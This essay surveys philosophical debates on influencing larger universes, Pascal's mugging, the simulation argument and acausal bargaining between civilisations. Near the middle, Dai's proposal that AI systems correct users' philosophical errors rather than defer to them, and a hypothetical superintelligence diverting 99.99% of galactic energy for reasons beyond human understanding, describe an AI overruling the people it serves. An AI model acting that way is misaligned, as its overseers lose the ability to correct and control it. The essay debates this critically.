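Weighting universes could remove the advantage of size. One commenter suggested that there might be a measure over all mathematical structures, meaning a set of weights that add up to one. The weights could come from algorithmic probability, which gives something less weight the longer the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a universe that takes 20 more bits to describe than ours gets about a millionth of our weight. A universe with simple laws, as ours may be, gets a fairly large share. An enormous universe can also have a short description (the number 3^^^3 takes only five characters to write), but it gets no extra weight for its size.

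Let *m* be our universe's share of the total weight. If a unit of weight can hold as much value in one universe as in another, complete control of all the others would be worth at most (1 − *m*)/*m* times as much as complete control of ours. If *m* is one in a million, that ratio is 999,999. This is large but far smaller than 3^^^3, and a small enough chance of success would cancel it out.

Dai replied by dividing credence in total utilitarianism into a bounded part, which includes views with weights like these, and an unbounded part. Dai saw no reason why larger universes couldn't be worth at least several orders of magnitude more than ours on most bounded views. The unbounded part is harder to assess because nobody knows how to make it work formally. Dai thought that if it can work, it very probably implies that we should try to control larger universes.

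Another commenter, who became Dai's main critic, doubted the claim about bounded views. The critic found a utilitarianism with an upper limit on the number of people too odd to be the main reason anyone cares about astronomical waste. The critic also asked why a view that weights universes by something other than a head count should give the large ones an overwhelming share.

Dai answered that density might matter more than size. Suppose a view spreads a universe's weight evenly over its regions of space and time. With only 10¹²⁰ operations available, well over 99% of our universe will never contain anything valuable, so nearly all of its weight falls on empty space. A universe packed with minds could be worth a hundred times as much with the same total weight. The critic accepted this for views that distribute weight by location, but pointed out that many views don't. For anyone who gives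 credence to a broad range of views, those other views supply most of the value of a sparse universe like ours, which brings the ratio between the two universes' values back towards one.

### The two-envelope problem

The critic also suspected that Dai was averaging incorrectly. In the two-envelope problem, you hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains *x*, the other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2. The average is 1.25*x*, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat the amount in your envelope as a fixed unit, when it is the smaller amount in one case and the larger in the other.

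Suppose a packed universe is worth 100 times as much as ours on one view, and the same as ours on another. As with Ana's and Ben's views, the result of combining these two views depends on what counts as one unit of value on each.

| Worth one unit on both views | Packed universe compared with ours, at 50% credence that they are equal | The same, at 10% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Our universe | 50.5 times | 90.1 times |
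| The packed universe | 2.0 times | 9.2 times |
| Both universes together | 2.9 times | 16.0 times |

In the first row, where our universe is the unit, the packed universe is worth 1 on one view and 100 on the other, which averages 50.5 at equal credence. In the second row, where the packed universe is the unit, ours is worth 1 on one view and 0.01 on the other. That averages 0.505, so the packed universe is only about twice as valuable. Now suppose a given effort is twenty times less likely to make a difference in the packed universe than in ours. On the first scale, we should still direct the effort at the packed universe, even at equal credence. On the other two scales, we should direct it at ours, even if we are 90% confident in the view that favours the packed one.

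This is why the critic thought that somebody with 10% credence in equality shouldn't arrive at a ratio of 100. If the packed universe is the unit, the ratio can't exceed 10, even if that universe is 3^^^3 times as valuable as ours on the other view. But using the packed universe as the unit is as much a choice as using our own. Someone who feels sure what a happy life here is worth, and is unsure only how to count lives elsewhere, has some reason to keep the value of our universe fixed. Someone who thinks of value as a share of everything that exists has more reason to keep the total fixed.

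Dai answered that we should avoid averaging and instead give each way of distributing weight over a universe its own delegates in the moral parliament. Dai then asked the critic to imagine that our universe is equally likely to support 10¹²⁰ operations or 10^(10¹²⁰), and that nobody can influence any other universe. Dai suggested that a large coalition of utilitarian delegates would be at least 100 times happier to learn that the number was the bigger one than the smaller one. Dai estimated that this coalition would include more than 80% of the delegates who care about astronomical waste, while the critic estimated 50% or 60%.

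Dai and the critic disagreed less on this than the rest of the exchange suggests, and their remaining dispute was about what follows from it. The critic said that a coalition of this size doesn't dominate, because many other delegates care about our universe too. If each group controls resources in proportion to its seats, Dai's coalition can use its share to search for larger universes, but it can't use the share of delegates who would rather create good lives here. The critic added that larger universes are much harder to influence except through trade, so only a very large multiplier would make the attempt worthwhile. Dai replied that trade with distant agents was not much more likely to work than escaping or persuading simulators, and that the post compared all of these with creating good lives in this universe.

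One reader raised the problem of fanaticism with an invented view, exponential total utilitarianism. It multiplies total wellbeing by the exponential of the population, so on a common scale it would outweigh every other view once the population was large enough. The reader proposed setting the scale for each theory separately, based on how much an agent devoted entirely to that theory could expect to achieve. Dai agreed, and had already been assuming something similar. But this method leads to answers like the third row of the table, where the packed universe still counts for more than ours by a fairly modest factor.

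### Is attainable value finite?

The case for larger universes is strongest if value has no upper limit. Sandberg and Manheim argue that value does have a limit for any decision we could face. They assume a single universe that obeys physics as we now understand it, and they count only what our decisions can change. We can never reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. The matter within that distance is finite and can store only a finite amount of information. The part of the Milky Way that we could occupy in the next 100,000 years could hold at most about 10¹³⁴ bits.

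On their account, valuing one state of the world above another means being disposed to choose it. If there are finitely many possible states, the best is only finitely many steps above the worst. This applies even to people who describe some goods as infinitely better than others. For example, someone might refuse to trade a human life for any number of blueberries. The Milky Way has too little mass to make 10⁴⁶ blueberries, so within the galaxy she would make the same choices whether she valued a life at 10⁴⁶ blueberries or infinitely.

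The argument sets aside all other universes from the start, so it doesn't refute Dai's, but it shows how much depends on those universes. Sandberg and Manheim note that non-causal decision theories create infinite value only when combined with a cosmology like Tegmark's, and only if nothing scales the total down to a finite measure. Supporters usually defend these theories by saying that agents who follow them get better results, so Sandberg and Manheim call it consistent but "a bit perverse" to use one to overturn the ordinary way of counting results. This seems more like discomfort than an objection. An evidential decision theorist who cares about distant people already counts correlated results, and has no obvious reason to stop counting at the edge of our universe.

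They also admit that their argument might be wrong, and any positive probability of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. If we based our decisions on that expected value, their finite limit would make no practical difference, and neither would what we know about how likely our plans are to work.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and promises to use magical powers to help 3^^^3 people. The promise is almost certainly false, but 3^^^3 is so large that maximising expected value seems to require paying. This is fanaticism again, and Dai's argument may be open to the same objection, since it also relies on a small chance of influencing an enormous amount of value.

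One commenter proposed a limit on how much we can care. You can ask the mugger to control a series of coin tosses. He might get a toss right by luck, but every failure counts against him, so a few dozen tosses can make his claim extremely improbable, and the improbability grows exponentially with the number of tosses. The commenter's instinct was that our concern can't grow much faster than exponentially either, though the commenter suspected this was too convenient. It is also unclear how the limit would apply to Dai's case, since we can't run this test on a distant universe.

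Sandberg and Manheim propose ignoring any probability too small for evidence to overcome. Suppose Robert turns down a certain dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion, and wins. His bank statement, the newspapers and everyone he knows confirm it, and together this evidence favours his having won by 10⁵⁰ to 1. His starting odds were so low that he should still think the odds are 10⁵⁰ to 1 against. It seems absurd to choose a gamble that one could never have good reason to believe one had won. Sandberg and Manheim generously allow for evidence as strong as e^(10¹²³) to 1, where e^(10¹²³) is around the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe.

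This rules out infinitesimal probabilities, but on its own it does little against Dai's argument. Someone who thinks they have a one in a billion chance of influencing a universe of 3^^^3 lives is far above the limit. Even at the limit, dividing 3^^^3 by e^(10¹²³) leaves a number very hard to distinguish from 3^^^3. The limit on probability works only if there is also a limit on value, and Dai's premise about other universes calls that into question.

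A more promising response is to question whether one should maximise expected value in such a case. A person who prefers a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200 has reason to change her mind if she expects to face many such choices, because the risk of ending up behind falls with every additional bet. Sandberg and Manheim observe that the question of which laws of physics are true comes up only once. The same is true of whether all mathematical structures exist. An agent who is cautious about gambles that it can't repeat could therefore reject this one without being cautious in everyday life.

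Dai wasn't sure whether the argument is a form of Pascal's mugging. Solving that puzzle may show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, for the same reasons that we shouldn't pay the mugger. But *Beyond Astronomical Waste* recommends getting into a position where we can work out the right thing to do, which isn't equivalent to paying.

This is a good reply as long as getting into that position requires little sacrifice or is worthwhile for other reasons. If a civilisation gave up most of what it valued to study larger universes, only because the prize might be so large, it would be gradually giving in to Pascal's mugger. The problem would also return once the study was finished. One commenter expected most people to accept a superintelligence that used the energy of one unused star for philosophical and astronomical calculations. Fewer would accept it if the superintelligence then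 announced that, for reasons beyond human understanding, it was putting 99.99% of the energy in every reachable galaxy into what looked like senseless waste.

### Becoming competent to judge

Dai concludes that a civilisation should protect and improve its philosophical competence, so that it can make the right decision when plans like these become possible. It could fail to notice that it can affect larger universes, or miscalculate the value of doing so. It could also wrongly extend its values to strange processes and beings they were never meant to cover, or choose the wrong way of exerting influence. If it has an 80% chance of avoiding each of these four mistakes, independently of the others, it has only about a 41% chance of avoiding them all. No experiment would reveal a mistake about how to value another universe, whereas an engineer usually discovers a mistake when the machine fails.

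The critic agreed that philosophical competence matters but didn't think this depended on other universes. A utilitarian who cared only about ours would still have to discover the best way to organise its matter. Dai replied that some people think we already understand enough to capture most of the value here, for example by abolishing suffering or building a world based on a good theory of fun. Others expect us to reach the necessary understanding without special effort. Both positions are less believable if the aim is to capture value from larger universes. For anyone who already doubts both positions, as the critic did, larger universes strengthen an already strong case for philosophical competence.

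Dai sees advanced AI as the best opportunity to improve our competence. Besides sharing our values, AI systems would need philosophical ability that keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

The critic replied that people who want AI to defer to humans generally mean humans who are free to deliberate, learn and change themselves, or to build an AI that is better at philosophy and put it in charge. Dai doubted that most people would use this freedom well. With the help of an AI that is brilliant at most things but leaves philosophy to them, they might encounter situations in which their values go badly wrong, and never recover. Or they might stop before they understand enough and feel no need to go further. The critic didn't see why an AI that overrules people about philosophy was a more natural remedy than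 one that overrules them about how to deliberate. Dai answered that how to deliberate is itself a difficult philosophical question, so the two proposals are much the same.

Both proposals face the difficulty that makes competence so important. If no experiment can show whether a conclusion about other universes is right, none can show directly whether an AI adviser is good at reaching such conclusions. People could test the adviser on questions where they already agree on the answer, but these are the questions on which they least need its help. A civilisation might therefore find it hard to tell whether an adviser is wise or only persuasive.

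Who is right about larger universes may not matter much in the near term. The critic argued that even an agent with 50% credence in a view on which infinite universes matter overwhelmingly should probably start by preventing waste in this universe, since it will need the resources for whatever it decides to try later. A reader of *Beyond Astronomical Waste* on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with Dai that the highest expected value probably lies beyond the finite universe we know, but thought this had only minor implications. In the reader's view, we should still keep humanity alive, improve its values and build safe AI. Dai's argument would mainly add improving philosophical competence to that list.

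A later reviewer of the post had once thought the whole subject dangerous to think about, because a philosophical mistake could doom a universe for a silly reason. The reviewer came to think that people with present-day human brains shouldn't try to affect other universes on a large scale, and should leave negotiating with them to vastly more capable minds that are confident in their philosophy. The reviewer thought people can now become the sort of agents who would be safe to make more powerful, in a way that somebody simulating them could detect. With low to moderate confidence, the reviewer also suggested asking which agents, simulated or not, we are choosing on behalf of, instead of asking whether we are in a simulation.

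## What changes if we may be living in a simulation?

It matters which agents we are choosing for, even if nobody ever leaves a simulation. Simulated people who choose as we do would live with the results in their own worlds, many of which might end long before anyone could reach another star. Whether a civilisation should still focus on the far future then depends on how many such people there are and how much each can affect.

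### What Bostrom's argument shows

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims must be true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that could run many such simulations do so.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

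If the first two are false, simulated people far outnumber everyone else. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, each with as many people as its real history. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, so about 99.9% of the people who seem to live in our period are simulated. We can't tell from our experience which group we belong to, so it seems we should be 99.9% confident that we are simulated.

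According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, this argument rules out the common view that there is a significant chance we will one day run such simulations but that we are not living in one now. It doesn't show that we are simulated, because one of the first two claims could be true. It assumes that computers could host conscious people, and it doesn't establish who the simulators are, what they want or how long they will keep a simulation running.

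Philosophers disagree widely about the probability that we live in a simulation. Bostrom put it at around 20% in 2005, according to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. David Chalmers puts it at 25% or more, while Schwitzgebel, in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, puts it between 0.1% and 1%. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) offers a new argument that we are probably simulated, but denies that running many simulations ourselves would necessarily make this more likely.

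### Weighing copies against an original

Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once, which may be better than focusing on the probability that you are simulated. A copy is anything that shares your present experience and makes decisions the same way you do, so that it decides whatever you decide. The rest of its surroundings can differ from yours. The correlation between copies' decisions is easier to defend than the one between our decisions and those of aliens in ECL, though it could fail if human decisions depend on quantum effects that would take too much computation to simulate.

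Suppose one original controls an amount of value *V*, and each of *N* simulated copies controls *v*. Their shared choice is worth *V* + *Nv*, so the copies matter more than the original only if *Nv* is greater than *V*. A causal decision theorist doesn't count what her copies do, but she can rank the options the same way by treating herself as equally likely to be any of the *N* + 1. Each option is then worth (*V* + *Nv*)/(*N* + 1) to her, and dividing every option's value by the same number doesn't change which is best.

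The two methods can give different answers if *N* is uncertain. Suppose a long-term project is worth 10¹² to an original and nothing in a simulation, which will end too soon. A near-term project is worth 1 to either. Without simulations, the long-term project is 10¹² times better.

| | Advantage of the long-term project, choosing for all copies | The same, choosing as one individual |
|---|---|---|
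| A million copies certainly exist | About 10⁶ | About 10⁶ |
| 1% chance that a million copies exist, otherwise none | About 10⁸ | About 10¹² |

In the second row, someone choosing for all her copies expects about 10,000 of them, so she values near-term good 10,000 times as much. Someone choosing as one individual is 99% sure that she is an original, so simulations make almost no difference to her. She would also get 10⁸ if she took her own existence as evidence that there are many people like her. Bostrom calls this the self-indication assumption and notes that it conflicts with other theories.

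Bostrom also gives an example in which the probability of being simulated changes but the expected number of copies doesn't. Suppose a fair quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator comes into existence, and any simulator will run vast numbers of simulations. If only one outcome happens, we might think there is a 50% chance that we are simulated. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, both outcomes happen, and most people like us are simulated. But the branch with the simulator has only half the weight, so the expected number of simulated copies is the same on both views. An agent who chooses for all its copies therefore has no obvious reason to act differently if many-worlds is true.

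The copies can have only a limited influence on the decision, because a civilisation can't run simulations that contain more computation than it has. If the simulators are civilisations like the one an original could become, and they devote 1% of their resources to simulating people like us, then on average *Nv* is at most about 1% of *V*. Tomasik makes this point, with an exception for the unlikely case in which aliens simulate us unusually often. The copies can still be decisive if near-term good is much easier to achieve, or if the simulators control far more resources than we ever could.

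### Acting as if in base reality

Some people conclude that we should act as if we were in base reality, the world that isn't a simulation. Tomasik quotes a remark by Michael Vassar about a man who thinks he is Napoleon and knows that everyone else who thinks they are Napoleon is in a mental institution. Vassar's point is that the man should still act like Napoleon, because a great deal depends on his actions if he is right. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, calls this kind of reasoning the exact inverse of Pascal's Wager: God almost certainly exists, but we should act as if he didn't because the stakes are higher if he doesn't.

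Matolcsi defends a version of this in a later post, *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). He suspects that simulators are especially interested in how people think about simulations, so anyone thinking about them is probably in a short simulation that contains little else. He thinks there is a decent chance that a message in the sky will thank him for his work once he finishes writing. But he wouldn't take a $100 bet that it will appear. If he won, the simulation would be about to end and the money would be useless, whereas in base reality he would lose money he could spend on reducing existential risk.

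The example shows that an agent can give a hypothesis a high probability and still give it little weight in decisions, but not that base reality always deserves most of the weight. The $100 is worthless in a simulation that is about to end, but relieving somebody's pain there may still have value, since the relief comes before the end and might happen in a great many simulations at once.

### Tomasik's case for the near term

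Tomasik illustrates the choice with two ways of helping wild animals. Replacing lawns with gravel would mean fewer insects suffering in the near future. Spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems in detail might prevent far more suffering, but only after an advanced civilisation exists. If the second project is 10¹² times better for an original and there are a million short-lived copies, it is still better overall, but only by a factor of about 10⁶, as in the table.

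His own calculation allows the number of simulations to grow with the size of the future. Let *R* be the amount of experience in the far future divided by the amount on Earth over the next century or two. Let *F* be the fraction of that future experience that belongs to simulations of whole planets at roughly our stage. An original Earth then has about *FR* simulated counterparts. *T* is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the future than now, and *D* is a discount for how hard this is. The advantage of long-term action is

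*TD* / (1/*R* + *F*).

Tomasik sets *T* at 10,000 because if just 0.01% of future experience is 10⁸ times as intense as ours, it raises the average by that factor. He sets *D* at one thousandth. He discounts by a factor of ten for ignorance, since someone might be 75% confident that a project will reduce the number of suffering animals soon, but only 53% confident that a project aimed at the far future will help rather than harm. He discounts by another factor of a hundred because later generations, or the AI systems that follow them, may have different values and undo the work. He guesses that *F* is one in a million.

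If *R* is 10³⁰, simulations reduce the advantage of long-term action from a factor of 10³¹ to about 10⁷. A larger future can't raise this much further, because it would also contain more simulations. The advantage cannot exceed *TD*/*F*, which is 10⁷ on these figures.

Near-term action is better only if *F* is greater than *TD* (ignoring 1/*R*, which is tiny). With Tomasik's values, *TD* is 10 and *F* can't be more than 1, so long-term action is better however common simulations are. Near-term action could be better if future experiences matter no more than ours, so that *T* is 1, and more than a thousandth of all future experience belongs to simulations like these. But Tomasik admits that *F* might be below 10⁻¹⁵, in which case long-term action would be at least 10¹⁶ times better. His argument therefore makes near-term work look much more valuable than before, but seldom more valuable than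 long-term work. He favours a mixture of both and more research on the question, while accepting that someone who only maximises expected value might do mostly long-term work.

### Are the simulations short, and is anybody else in them?

The calculation depends on the assumption that most simulations end early. This is plausible because many short simulations use no more computation than one long one, and a simulation of real history becomes less accurate as errors build up. A long simulation might also come to contain computers that run simulations of their own, and the simulators would have to supply the computation for those too. Schwitzgebel agrees that if we are simulated, we should take seriously the possibility that our world is small or brief, and gives this as a reason to hope that we aren't.

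If some simulations are long, long-term action matters in those too. Two simulations, each with a future a fifth as large as the original's, would raise the value of long-term action from *V* to 1.4*V*. They would add almost nothing to the case for near-term good, because the period before expansion is a small part of a long simulation.

Small simulations are a bigger problem for Tomasik, because near-term help does good only if its recipients exist. The economist Robin Hanson imagines a simulation of one party at the turn of the millennium, run so that a person from the future can attend. If that guest leaves the party for the city, the simulators might erase the other guests and create people in the street instead. A donation to Ethiopia made inside such a simulation would help nobody, because Ethiopia would not be simulated.

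The computing power needed to simulate everyone on Earth could instead simulate one person about seven billion times. Tomasik replies that few simulators would want huge numbers of one particular person, while many would want a varied population. He also thinks it is hard to fake someone's friends and family convincingly without simulating them, and hard to make those people convincing without simulating their acquaintances too. Matolcsi gives small simulations much more weight, at least for people who are thinking about simulations. If he is right, most copies of someone reading Tomasik's argument may be in small simulations, with no distant people to help.

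The argument also works only if the copies count morally. If a thousand identical lives matter no more than one, helping the same person in a thousand simulations does no more good than helping them once. Tomasik finds this view hard to accept because, if the universe is infinite, every possible human experience may already occur somewhere, and on this view nobody could make things better or worse by causing another. Doubt that simulated people are conscious also weakens the argument, but it reduces the value of long-term action too, because most minds in a very large future would probably be digital.

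Even successful near-term action may do less than it seems, because it can affect how many simulations there are. Imagine a simulation with 10,000 years of wild-animal life for every year of human life. Its inhabitants reduce habitats by 90%, leaving 1,000 years. If animal and human minds use all the computing power, and the simulators use what this frees up to run more simulations of the same kind, they can run 9.991 times as many. Total wild-animal life then falls only from 10,000 years to 9,991. The effect is much weaker if most of the computing power goes into things like weather and soil, or if the simulators don't want more simulations. It also doesn't apply to projects such as more humane slaughter, which prevent suffering without noticeably reducing the computing power the simulation needs.

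### A small gift from a much larger universe

The simulators might also control so much that even a small gift from them would be worth more than our whole universe. In his first post, Matolcsi suggests that most of the expected value may come from this possibility, even for a utilitarian. Suppose the simulators have 10²⁰ times the resources we could ever reach, and there is a one in a million chance that they will give us a billionth of what they have. The expected gift is then worth 100,000 times as much as everything in our universe. In the model, this makes *v* larger than *V*, so a single simulated copy matters more than the original.

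We have little evidence that the simulators are so rich. *Simulation Inferences* argues that a universe must be larger than any universe it simulates, since it contains the simulation. But this minimum size depends only on what the simulators actually compute. If they simulate the Earth in detail and fake the light from distant galaxies, their universe could be smaller than ours appears to be.

In a later post, Matolcsi treats these gifts as a minor complication. He grants that decisions in a simulation could matter more than decisions in a small base reality if the rewards come from a huge outer universe. But the decisions of that universe's inhabitants matter even more, so he thinks base realities still deserve most of the weight. This reply works only if those inhabitants could be in our position. People who can see that their universe allows vastly more computation than ours aren't copies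 of us, and our choices don't determine theirs. The reply is better if they once faced the same choices while knowing as little about their universe as we do about ours.

The possibility of a gift is a serious challenge to acting as if we were in base reality. But it depends on a small chance of an enormous reward, so it raises the same worries about fanaticism as the search for larger universes. It also doesn't tell us what to do, because an agent can't try to earn a gift without some idea of what the giver wants.

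### What might simulators want?

The main clue to why someone might simulate us is the period in which we seem to live. Many possible simulators would be interested in a civilisation that is about to develop advanced AI and perhaps settle space, but for different reasons. They might be descendants of a civilisation like ours who run simulations to influence an AI's behaviour. Matolcsi points out that in that case they would be testing the AI, and might not expect anything from us.

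*Our Reality: A Simulation Run by a Paperclip Maximizer* describes less friendly simulators. A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might simulate young civilisations to find out what goals the AIs they create tend to have, and so how much of its resources it should devote to defending itself against them. It would have no reason to reward kindness. Schwitzgebel likewise sees little reason to expect simulators to be kind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are we so good to simulate* very tentatively guesses that simulations for science or trade make up more than a hundred-thousandth of everything that exists, weighted by how much each thing counts. Even if that is right, we can't infer from it which behaviour the simulators would reward.

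Simulators who are doing research may simply want us to behave naturally. Tomasik considers whether we could help them by making discoveries, but thinks they would do better to use advanced AI than to simulate a world of humans. They might still learn from how our civilisation develops, but this gives us no particular reason to choose one action over another. If they run thousands of simulations, ours also adds very little to what they learn. Bostrom notes that the purpose of a simulation could require simulators not to interfere, so they may also have a reason not to reward anyone.

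Matolcsi's best guess is that the simulators value ordinary morality, such as treating others as we would like them to treat us. He also suggests being especially kind to young AIs, because the simulators may be descended from systems like them, though he thinks we have obligations to the AIs we create regardless. He occasionally tries praying. He doesn't expect an answer, but says it would be really embarrassing if asking worked and we had never tried.

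Like Omega and No-mega, different simulators may reward opposite policies. Let *p* be the probability that simulators reward a policy and *q* the probability that they reward its opposite, with a reward of *r* times the value of our universe in either case. The policy's expected advantage is (*p* − *q*)*r*. If we have no reason to favour one hypothesis, *p* equals *q* and the rewards cancel out. But if *r* is 10¹¹, the size of the gift in the earlier example before accounting for its probability, a difference of one in ten billion between *p* and *q* is worth ten universes. Being vaguely unsure what simulators want therefore isn't enough to make the rewards cancel. An agent who takes such rewards at face value would have to follow even the faintest clue about what simulators want, though nobody can judge probabilities that finely.

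### Is using our universe well still the best policy?

Matolcsi thinks there is some chance that simulators reward civilisations in proportion to how much of their universe they put to good use. The simulators might do this to trade with civilisations that control a lot. If they create *k* units of value for every unit we create, this multiplies the value of every plan by 1 + *k*, so the best plan stays the same. A civilisation could then aim to use its universe well without knowing whether it was in a simulation.

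This assumes that the simulators agree with us about what counts as a good use. If Ana fills her galaxies with happy lives and the simulators care only about art, they may give her nothing, and they might have rewarded a smaller project much more. They could also dislike expansion because it takes more computing power to simulate. Simulating a planet-sized computer probably takes at least a planet-sized computer, so they may switch off any simulation whose inhabitants begin to build one.

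Suppose that they do, and that a civilisation considers waiting 1,000 years before it expands. In base reality, if the resources last a billion years, waiting loses about a millionth of the future's value. If that future is worth 10¹² centuries of life on Earth as it is now, the original loses a million centuries, while each of a million simulated copies gains ten centuries it wouldn't otherwise have had. The copies' total gain is ten million centuries, ten times the original's loss. But if the simulators have a fixed budget, they will run fewer simulations when each lasts longer, and the gain could disappear.

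The answer therefore depends on how the simulators would respond, which nobody knows. Matolcsi tentatively concludes that we shouldn't act differently, though he finds it a little suspicious that such powerful beings would make no practical difference. His conclusion is reasonable for now, because we know something about how to use our own universe well and almost nothing about how to please anyone outside it. We would have a reason to act differently if we found good evidence that simulators reward restraint, or that they stop simulations when expansion begins.

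## What gives a civilisation bargaining power over beings it will never meet?

Like simulators, civilisations elsewhere might respond to how we use our universe. If acausal trade or ECL works, they may serve our values because we serve theirs. What we get in return depends on our bargaining power, which is our ability to secure good terms. That power can depend as much on how we make decisions as on what resources we control. More resources don't always improve the terms, but where they do, we have reason to secure as much of the universe as we can, even if we end up using hardly any of it for our own values.

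### The Nash bargaining solution

A party accepts a deal only if it does better than it would without one. Treutlein gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can each spend resources on either person's goal. Alice has 10 units and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Bob's returns diminish, so *x* units that one person spends on his goal are worth √(2*x*) to him. Without a deal, each spends everything on their own goal, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. This outcome is called their disagreement point.

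They can do better because Bob's last units achieve little, while Alice's first units would achieve a lot for him. The Nash bargaining solution, which divided two universes between Tom's and Eve's delegates, maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Under it, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, which gives her 11.3 and him 3.85. Bob's goal receives 3.7 units instead of 5, but they achieve more for him because half come from Alice.

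Maximising the product is the only rule that meets four plausible conditions. It selects a deal that no party could improve on without making another worse off, it doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its utility, it treats parties in the same position alike, and its result doesn't change if an option it didn't select is removed. Game theorists have also modelled two parties who take turns making offers, with some chance each time that the talks collapse. As that chance shrinks towards zero, their deal approaches Nash's.

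Distant civilisations can't take turns making offers, but Treutlein still uses bargaining theory because they have to arrive at the same compromise without communicating, so they will look for a rule that stands out. Treutlein thinks other civilisations are more likely to settle on Nash's rule than on its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because Nash's is simpler and has more support. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Google Scholar searches turn up more than ten times as many papers on Nash's rule, though Treutlein admits that this may partly reflect Nash's fame and his having published first. The habits of human economists are very weak evidence about aliens, but a civilisation that wants to cooperate with strangers has to guess which rule they use.

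### Bargaining without knowing who the others are

Treutlein's 2023 model treats ECL as a bargaining game of incomplete information, in which the players, unlike Alice and Bob, are uncertain about each other's goals and resources. Each player is a civilisation in its own universe, and its type consists of its values and what it can make. All the civilisations start with the same probabilities for the types, and each then updates on its own type. Each chooses once, committing to a policy for using its resources.

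Since a civilisation can't tell the others apart, the bargain is between types. Let *x*ₜ be the utility that type *t* expects from a compromise, *d*ₜ the utility it expects at the disagreement point, and *p*ₜ the prior probability of the type. The solution maximises the product of (*x*ₜ − *d*ₜ)^*p*ₜ over all types, so more probable types have more weight.

Suppose three quarters of civilisations have one set of values and a quarter have another. Each civilisation can make 1 unit of what it values, or about 0.71 units for each set of values. If nobody cooperates, the common values get 0.75 units per civilisation and the rare ones get 0.25. Treutlein calculates that the Nash bargaining solution raises these figures to about 0.92 and 0.39. The common values still get more in total, but the rare ones gain proportionally more (56% against 23%) because most civilisations hold the other values and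 can help them.

Whether such a compromise is feasible depends on what each civilisation believes its own choice implies about the others. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated, under which no player expects to do better by acting differently. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is such an equilibrium if each player believes that the other will defect if she does.

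Treutlein proves that every outcome that leaves all types at least as well off as if each pursued its own values is a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash solution, but also a compromise that gives almost all the gains to one type. Cooperation makes sense if civilisations have suitable beliefs about each other, but the proof doesn't give them a reason to hold those beliefs, and it doesn't pick out one compromise.

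The gains depend on how likely each civilisation thinks it is that others have different values, and on how quickly its returns diminish. They fall with the square of this probability if value grows with the square root of resources, but much more slowly if value grows with their logarithm. The table shows the gains under Treutlein's formulas for two equally common types of civilisation, each of which may expect to meet mostly its own type.

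| Probability that another civilisation has the other type's values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

If returns are logarithmic, the first few units that a civilisation spends on a stranger's values do a great deal of good at little loss to itself. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which reaching some agreement matters far more to everybody than getting a larger share. But all these gains come from diminishing returns or from things that please both types at once. Ana, whose values are linear, gains nothing from spreading her resources around, so she benefits from a trade only if a distant partner can make what she wants with fewer resources than she would need.

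### Does more control here buy more elsewhere?

One simple argument favours building a strong position before worrying about trade. A civilisation may not know what it will finally value or what strangers want, but in any case it can offer them something only in the worlds where it survives and controls resources. Suppose that success means controlling 1,000 galaxies, and that trade makes each galaxy ten times as valuable to the civilisation. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point is then worth the equivalent of 100 galaxies instead of 10. On this argument, trade makes success more valuable without changing what a civilisation should do to achieve it.

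*Universes can specialize*, a 2026 LessWrong post, keeps the aim of using the universe's resources but changes what they are used for. Suppose you want as many "widgets" as possible. Our universe may be poor at producing them, while a universe with different physics could produce more than our current notation can express. Ours may be comparatively good at producing "diamonds", meaning that making one here requires giving up less of other goods than it would elsewhere. The post predicts that advanced civilisations will simulate other universes, find out what their inhabitants want, and make whatever their own universe is best suited to making. We would then fill most of our universe with diamonds and get our widgets from other universes. Those who want diamonds needn't be able to make widgets themselves, as long as someone in the chain of exchange can.

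The post doesn't claim that this idea is new. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the experts it quotes, thought that people working on acausal trade already treated specialisation as a baseline, though other economic considerations might lead them to depart from it.

In a simple example, civilisations A and B want different goods. With one unit of resources, each can make 1 of the good it wants or 10 of the good the other wants. Each gets 1 if they make their own goods and 10 if they make each other's. If A's resources double, it can make 2 of its own good or 20 of B's.

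| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resources, no deal | 1 | 1 |
| Equal resources, both specialise | 10 | 10 |
| A has twice as much, no deal | 2 | 1 |
| A has twice as much, Nash solution | 10 | 20 |
| A has twice as much and trades one for one with many partners like B | 20 | 10 each |

A gets 10 under the Nash solution whether or not its resources double, and all the extra output goes to B. After the doubling, the gains over the disagreement point are 8 for A and 19 for B, and their product is 152. If A kept a tenth of its resources to make its own good, the gains would be 8.2 and 17, and the product would fall to about 139. B is already making as much of A's good as it can, so A can get more only by making some itself, which it does inefficiently.

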